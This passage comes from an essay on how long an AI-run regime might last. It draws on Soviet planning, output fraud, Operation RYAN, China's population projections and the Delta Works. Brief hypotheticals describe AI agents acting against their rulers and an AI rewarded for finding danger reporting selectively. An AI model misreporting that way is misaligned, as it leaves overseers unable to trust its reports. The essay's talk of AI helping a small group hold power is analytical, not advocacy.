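If rulers lived longer, there would be fewer successions, but they could still quarrel or change their minds. An AI successor that kept the founders' goals would solve the succession problem Caplan describes more completely, but the founders would no longer be in control.

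New technology has also changed what people value. Forethought notes that agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. It expects such changes to matter less once one group is dominant, because no invention would then give a powerless faction enough advantage to overtake that group. This argument is reasonable if the group runs a world government, but weak if it runs one country among many.

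AI might slow some kinds of institutional ageing but not others. *The mortality of companies* describes one theory in which old firms accumulate rules and stagnant relationships that make change difficult, and another in which firms become so well adapted to their surroundings that any change in them does harm. A regime could fix the first problem by restoring its AI officials from an old copy, but this would make the second worse, because the copy would be suited to earlier conditions.

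Some causes of collapse would be new. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents might act against the regime, and a ruler can't deter them with prison or shame as he can a human official. AI would also take people's jobs, leaving many citizens with grievances and little to lose. The point about deterrence is sound but incomplete, because a ruler can reset or delete an AI system that misbehaves if somebody notices in time. The unemployed would be a danger mainly while the rulers still depended on human soldiers, who might be unwilling to act against a crowd that included their own relatives.

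A regime run by identical AI systems would also lose an unplanned safeguard that human regimes have had. Geddes and colleagues found that about half of dictatorships outlast the fall of their dictator, because other insiders can take over. If every AI commander has the same flaw, there may be no other part of the regime left to take over when the flaw appears.

### Whether the record still applies

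One argument for treating the record as a fair base rate is that earlier inventions changed it little. Chinese emperors' reigns followed the same pattern for more than two thousand years, through great changes in weapons, administration and communication. Rulers gained new tools, but so did their generals, rivals and subjects. Many of those rulers must also have believed they had finally secured their position.

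Forethought replies that past instability had specific causes and that AGI could remove most of those causes. It also points out that world government became technologically feasible only recently, so its absence so far is weak evidence about how likely one is in the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a loyal model, which no past ruler could do with officials.

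Both views may be right about different periods. A new AI-assisted regime would probably still have foreign rivals, human soldiers and AI systems of uncertain loyalty, so the record of past dictatorships is a reasonable guide to its early years. The record becomes much less informative only if the regime becomes dominant and solves the problem of AI loyalty. At the usual 4.8% annual risk, the regime would have a 23% chance of lasting long enough to do this if it took thirty years, and an 86% chance if it took three. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly a group could move from ordinary rule to the secure kind that Forethought describes.

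People living under such a regime could learn something about how long it will last from how long it has already survived. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is a new, sturdy kind with a 0.07% risk of ending each year, and a 90% chance that it is an ordinary dictatorship. If it survives fifty years, the chance that it is sturdy rises to 56%, because few ordinary dictatorships last that long. But if the alternative to the sturdy kind is a state whose risk starts at 0.1% a year and rises with age, as in the earlier table, the chance rises only to about 10.5%, and they would learn almost nothing about the next thousand years from the first fifty.

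## Case histories of long-range state planning

To judge how well rulers foresaw or directed events, historians need more than the date their regime ended. They need cases in which a state made a forecast or a plan, acted on it and left records. Soviet planners, the KGB, China's birth planners, Dutch engineers and the Swedish navy all provide such cases, with very different results.

### How Gosplan balanced supplies

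The Soviet Union largely replaced markets with central planning. Each year Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, tried to match the supply of thousands of goods with demand, as the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances* explains. Gosplan began by sending draft targets, called control figures, down the hierarchy.

Suppose the government wants 10,000 more tractors, each needing two tonnes of steel. Gosplan has to find 20,000 tonnes of steel and, if making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, 20,000 tonnes of coal. If mining a tonne of coal uses up 20 kilograms of steel, that coal takes another 400 tonnes of steel, which takes another 400 tonnes of coal. With two goods the corrections soon become tiny, but with thousands of goods each correction can change the amounts needed of many others.

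*Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) examines what planners did in practice, using formerly secret files from the 1930s. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, mostly set broad totals, such as the output of heavy industry. Gosplan, the state planning agency, had about 700 specialists, while each ministry had between 1,000 and 8,000, so the ministries that had to carry out the plan also did most of the detailed planning.

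The plans were usually late. The planning year began on 1 January, but in 1937 most metal factories didn't get final approval for their plans until August or September. Until then they worked from provisional agreements, which almost any superior could change. Officials raised one steelworks' quarterly output target by 30% halfway through the quarter.

Planners also knew little about what factories needed. The minister for heavy industry was dismayed to learn that his factories had met their targets for years with only 40 to 50% of the supplies they had asked for. His head of supply described giving one branch 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened. "We do this on the basis of feel; there is no explanation," he said. He might have learned something from this crude experiment if factories had reported their results honestly.

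The Soviet Union, the best-known case of long-range planning, ran its economy through quarterly plans. Markevich and Gregory say the five-year plans had no real role in running it. Planners worked mainly three months ahead and corrected problems as they appeared. This detect-and-respond control was wasteful, but the party ran the economy this way for about sixty years. In a book based on the archives, Gregory argues that a basic conflict between planners and producers blocked reform throughout that time.

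### What the factories reported

Soviet managers earned bonuses and promotions by meeting their targets, so many lied about output. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 cases that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962. In the cases with enough information to calculate it, the falsely reported output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The typical lie was probably smaller, since serious cases were more likely to reach a court or Moscow. Former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare.

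False reports of Soviet factory output lasted because the people who should have exposed them also benefited. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August target, but it didn't meet that target until 15 September. By the end of September, it was 44% short of that month's target. The provincial party secretary, whose reputation depended on the factory, quietly told the director to make up the difference in five days. On 2 October, the factory reported that it had met the September target, almost two weeks before it did, and it then won third prize in a national contest. The workers knew the truth and began to grumble.

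The same thing happened on a much larger scale after 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption by 1965. Deliveries had to rise from 8 million tonnes a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Riazan province, promised spectacular increases, and other regions followed. Officials had huge numbers of animals slaughtered, including horses. They counted some deliveries more than once as the meat moved between provinces, and counted meat that farms had yet to deliver. When the scandal broke in January 1961, Larionov shot himself.

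Even the accurate early figures were misleading, because slaughtering a herd produces a lot of meat at first and much less later. Party investigators had received warnings, but they admitted in 1961 that they had failed to put the evidence together or tell the party's leaders.

### Why the Soviet Union never built OGAS

Better information might have helped, and Soviet scientists proposed a way to get it. Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and computer specialist, suggested a network of military computer centres that would work on economic problems in peacetime. Gerovitch writes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the armed forces didn't want to mix military and civilian work.

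Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, worked from 1962 on a larger plan, usually called OGAS (short for "national automated system"). P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a design with one centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. The state would still have made the economic decisions, but CIRSD, a policy institute, says computer models were supposed to predict where supply and demand would balance. Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The Politburo refused him the money he needed, and the next party congress approved only local systems.

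Gosplan, the Central Statistical Administration and the ministries opposed OGAS because they feared losing influence (TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*). Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, also blames OGAS's failure on competition between self-interested institutions, and contrasts it with the cooperation and public funding behind ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet.

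Soviet ministries bought computers in the 1970s, but each built its own system, and the systems couldn't exchange data. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) says the number of documents in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing a flat iron.

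Nobody knows whether OGAS would have worked. Faster computers could have helped planners match the supply of steel and coal to demand more accurately, but the calculations would still have relied on the same false reports. American officials had expected computers to help the Soviet Union far more. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that computer control could give the country "a tremendous advantage" by 1970.

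The twelve rulers in the earlier examples might meet the same resistance if they asked officials to install AI systems that would expose or replace them. They could avoid some of it by collecting data directly from cameras, phones and machines. But until robots can install and maintain those devices, the rulers would have to rely on people who may have something to hide.

### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet KGB, ordered its officers to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the West. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute, has published the speeches in which Andropov announced it.

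The KGB needed only days or weeks of warning of a nuclear attack, but its operation to detect one ran for years. Hundreds of officers worked on it, and by 1984 they had a catalogue of 292 indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Many of the indicators concerned offices in Washington, and one was activity in the White House car park.

The Soviet Union also had a computer model that used military, political and economic data to estimate the risk of an attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes a declassified American review that dates the model to 1979. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted items, and the review found that Soviet leaders depended heavily on the model during the 1983 war scare (Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*).

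The model's builders had no way to check those weights, because no country had ever launched a nuclear missile attack. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* cites the memory of Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941 as an influence on the operation, but that was a single case from a conventional war.

The way officers reported made false alarms even more likely. Suppose each of the 292 indicators has a 5% chance of looking suspicious in any month for a harmless reason, such as officials working late on a budget. In a peaceful month, about 15 will look suspicious. If officers report those 15 and ignore the other 277, headquarters receives warnings month after month. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* suggests that a network primed to report anything suspicious created ideal conditions for a false alarm. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his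 colleagues passed on alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

By autumn 1983, fear of war had reached the Politburo and the military General Staff. It's harder to say how much of that fear came from RYAN, because the United States had also been acting more aggressively. A CIA article released by the National Security Archive calls Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane". The Kremlin also played up the danger at home for political reasons.

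The monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, five years after Andropov's death. No attack came, but that couldn't prove the operation unnecessary, because a quiet month could mean either that the enemy had no plans or that it was hiding them well. A ruler who asks an AI to look for plots would face the same problem, unless somebody also counted how often its warnings were wrong.

### China's hundred-year population projections

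Song Jian was a Chinese missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union who specialised in cybernetics. In the late 1970s he began to apply control theory to births. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that he "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for warning about the limits to growth, then persuaded China's leaders that his solution was scientific.

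It helped that Song had the support of Qian Xuesen, who had been Mao's trusted science adviser (UCI School of Social Sciences, *Of Population Projections and Projectiles*, 2010). Song's computer projections "wowed" the audience at important meetings on population, according to Marketplace's 2010 report on Greenhalgh's book.

The projections covered a century. In one, the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women went on having three children each. A population roughly replaces itself at 2.1 children per woman, so at three children per woman, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before. Small differences in the assumed birth rate therefore lead to very large differences in population after four generations, or about a hundred years.

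| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Size after four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.43 times | 4.2 times |
| 2.5 | 1.19 times | 2.0 times |
| 2.1 | the same | the same |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 0.26 times |

Song Jian's projection was weak because it assumed that China's birth rate would stay at three children per woman. The rate had fallen from almost six in 1970 to less than three by the end of the decade, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. The future he projected was therefore never likely, even if his arithmetic was correct. The government nevertheless began limiting most couples to one child in 1980.

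Parents, unlike missiles, could react to being controlled. Many families preferred sons, which led to a shortage of women. Some parents didn't register their children, especially rural girls, so official figures no longer reliably showed how many children had been born.

### How many births the policy prevented

The demographer Daniel Goodkind estimated that the one-child programme had made China's population 400 million smaller by 2015, which matches the government's own claim. But the estimate depends on what birth rates would have been without the programme, and critics called his assumption about them the "secret ingredient" in a numbers game. Goodkind told Science's *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017) that he assumed a jump from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980, partly because China had lowered the marriage age.

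A sudden jump of that size is hard to believe after a decade of rapid decline, though some rebound is plausible because couples who had delayed having children might then have had them. The dispute shows that a ruler may learn little about the effect of a national policy even after 35 years and hundreds of millions of births.

Officials were also slow to accept evidence that births had fallen too far. Surveys kept finding 1.5 children per woman or fewer, but officials used 1.8 in their projections to allow for unregistered births. This adjustment was reasonable in principle, but it let them dismiss the low survey results. The 2010 census showed that the population had grown more slowly than they expected.

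Golley recounts in *Population and the Economy* that China's government ended the one-child policy on 1 January 2016 and allowed two children. It allowed three in 2021, according to *Having Sown the Wind, China Will Reap the Whirlwind*, a Law & Liberty essay that attacks the policies as government overreach. The population began to shrink in 2022, from about 1.4 billion. Relaxing the limit could not quickly reverse its effects, because the one-child policy had reduced births in the 1990s, leaving fewer women to have children in the 2020s.

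That delay also makes some population forecasts reliable. Eberstadt (2019) argues in *China's Demographic Outlook to 2040 and Its Implications* that we have a fairly good picture of China in 2040 because most of the people who will live there then are already alive there. A forecaster can count today's 30-year-olds and estimate quite accurately how many 50-year-olds there will be in twenty years. In a hundred years almost everyone counted today will have died, so a forecast that far ahead depends on choices by people not yet born.

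### The Delta Works

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through the dykes of the south-western Netherlands. The flood killed more than 1,800 people and destroyed about 9,000 buildings, according to van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). The water rose far above any level previously recorded in the country. Johan van Veen, a hydraulic engineer, had warned of such a flood since the 1930s, but almost nobody listened (Canon van Nederland, *The disastrous night of 1953*).

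The government appointed a committee of experts, the Delta Committee, to prevent another disaster. The committee had to decide how high the dykes should be. No dyke can stop every possible flood, and each extra metre costs money. The mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how to balance the cost of building against the expected damage from floods.

In a simplified version of his method, p is the yearly chance that the sea will come over the existing dyke. Raising the dyke by x metres cuts that chance to p × e^(−αx), where α measures how quickly higher floods become rarer. A flood does damage V, each extra metre costs k, and money earns interest at a rate r. The total cost to minimise is the cost of building plus the value today of all expected future damage:

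kx + (V/r) × p × e^(−αx)

This is lowest when

x = (1/α) × ln(αpV/(rk)).

Suppose the sea has a 1 in 300 chance of coming over the dyke each year, and each extra metre of height makes this ten times less likely. A flood would do 10 billion guilders of damage, each metre costs 50 million, and the interest rate is 2%. The best choice is to raise the dyke by about 1.9 metres, which cuts the yearly chance to about 1 in 23,000.

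The height this plan requires depends on the logarithm of the flood damage, so errors in the damage estimate change it little. If the damage were twice what the engineers thought, they would need to add only 30 centimetres. By contrast, a modest error in the birth rate doubled or halved Song's projected population after a century.

For the most heavily populated part of the coast, the Delta Committee chose a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Dykes that held back water up to exactly that level would have about a 90% chance of keeping the sea out for a thousand years. No tide record was anywhere near 10,000 years long, so the experts had to extend the pattern of smaller floods to larger ones that nobody had seen. They could test the pattern against many ordinary storms, whereas the KGB had no nuclear missile attacks to study.

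Between 1954 and 1997, the Dutch built the Delta Works, which comprise five storm surge barriers, two sets of sluices and six dams (Watersnoodmuseum's *The history of the Delta Works*). The final barrier, near Rotterdam, stays open for ships unless computers forecast dangerously high water and close it. The Dutch combine a plan for rare floods with short-range forecasts that they can check against the tide every day.

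The Dutch have also changed their flood defence plan. *Framing the Flood* (de Groot, 2025) identifies 1976 and 2018 as turning points in how they treated nature. In 1976 they replaced a planned solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a barrier that normally stays open, which preserved the estuary's tides and shellfish. In 2018 they began leaving the sluices of another estuary partly open so that fish could migrate. In 2017 the government adopted new safety standards that take more account of what a flood would do to the people behind each dyke.

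Further changes will be necessary. Under the same assumption about extra height, a 30-centimetre rise in sea level doubles the chance of flooding. People can also increase the danger by building more homes behind dykes they believe are safe. Unlike the sea, though, a group of plotters would look for the weakest point in the defences and could submit false reports.

### Oaks for the Swedish navy

Sweden lost its territory in northern Germany, with its large oak forests, after the Napoleonic Wars. The state needed oak for warships, so in the 1830s it planted about 300,000 oaks on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern. Jönköping Municipality and the International Oak Society both confirm the date and number. The island's tourist information, *Visingsö's Oak Forest*, adds that in 1975 somebody told the head of the navy that the first oaks were ready. The navy declined the timber, having stopped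 building wooden warships long before. The trees are still there, though the story of the message may have been embellished.

The foresters correctly forecast the oaks' growth about 140 years ahead. They knew how fast oaks grow, the trees did not react to the plan, and nobody had to keep adjusting it. But they could not know what warships would be made of when the trees matured. Denmark, France, Britain and the United States also planted or protected oaks for ships that their navies never built.

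The mistake did Sweden little harm, because oak has other uses. People now make floors from the timber, and visitors enjoy the forest. In France, beams from a forest grown for the navy helped to rebuild the spire of Notre-Dame. A long-range plan does less harm if its product is still useful after the original purpose has gone. An army of AI systems built to defend one ideology might be much harder to repurpose.

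### Four differences between the plans

The table leaves out OGAS, since the Soviet Union never built it.

| Plan | Did the target react? | Did planners hear about errors? | Could they revise the plan? | Did the goal outlive its authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet supply plans | Yes, managers hid supplies and lied about output | Often late or not at all | Yes, so often that factories couldn't rely on it | Yes, until the state collapsed |
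| Operation RYAN | Yes, Western governments could hide plans or offer reassurance | Officers had little reason to report doubts | Yes, but they kept looking for an attack | Yes, for at least five years after Andropov died |
| One-child policy | Yes, parents hid births and chose sons | Yes, but officials discounted the evidence | Yes, after 35 years | For decades, then the government reversed it |
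| Delta Works | The sea didn't, but people built behind the dykes | Not before 1953, but much more openly afterwards | Yes, several times | Yes |
| Visingsö oaks | No | Foresters could see the trees growing | Only by finding another use for the wood | No, but the trees did |

The two most successful forecasts were of floods and oak growth, which don't respond to plans. That fits the theoretical arguments about forecasts that change behaviour, but it may not have been the decisive difference. The Netherlands also had a free press, competing parties and engineers who could publish their calculations. There are at least four differences between the cases, and five cases are too few to tell how much each one mattered.

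Soviet officials changed their plans constantly, often because a powerful minister had complained or a superior needed more steel. The Dutch changed theirs less often and for better reasons. A ruler with AI could revise every plan each morning, but this would help only if the revisions were based on evidence.

The Dutch goal of preventing floods has lasted because every generation living below sea level has its own reason to share it, whether or not it feels loyal to the engineers of 1953. In a small ruling group, by contrast, each new ruler would want to keep power, but would not necessarily want to keep the founders' friends, ideology or chosen heirs in power.

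### Which failures AI might have prevented

AI could have corrected some of the calculation errors. It could have balanced Gosplan's thousands of goods in hours, before the year began, and shown China's leaders a range of projections, including some in which births kept falling. It might have exposed the Riazan figures within weeks by comparing slaughter records with herd sizes, since party investigators already had much of the evidence but hadn't assembled it.

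Other failures occurred because officials had incentives to hide information. Ministries withheld data because it gave them power, and the party secretary in Chelyabinsk knew about the false reports and helped to hide them. An AI that read only official documents would have learned what these officials wanted Moscow to believe. Cameras and sensors in the factory could have revealed the unfinished tanks, but Glushkov's experience suggests that the ministries would have fought to keep control of the equipment.

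RYAN had some problems that AI could have fixed and some that it could not. An AI with no career to protect could have reported the 277 indicators that looked normal along with the 15 suspicious ones. But without past attacks to study, it could not have learned how much weight to give each indicator. And if its developers had rewarded it for finding signs of danger, it might have reported selectively, much as the officers in London did.

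Officials sometimes had good information and ignored it. Johan van Veen correctly warned before the 1953 flood that Dutch dykes were too low, and surveys in the 1990s correctly showed that China's birth rate had fallen below replacement level. A better forecast helps only if somebody with power will act on it. A small ruling group could remove that obstacle by letting AI act on its own forecasts, but they would give up some of their control.

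In 1960 the experts wanted to dam off the Eastern Scheldt, a Dutch estuary, but by 1976 many people cared more about keeping the estuary alive. Better AI might have predicted that change of values, but no forecast could have settled which goal the government should choose.

### Why famous cases mislead

Historians write about plans that ended in disaster or produced something remarkable. Suppose 80 of 100 state plans succeed and 20 fail. If historians write a book about half the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, there will be ten books about failures and four about successes. A reader of all fourteen would think that 71% of state plans fail, when only 20% do.

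The available archives are also biased toward governments that fell. Researchers can read Soviet planning files because the Soviet Union collapsed, and much of what they know about RYAN comes from papers the Stasi left behind in East Germany. Governments that stay in power usually keep such files closed, so some of them could forecast and steer events far better than Gosplan or the KGB did without historians knowing.
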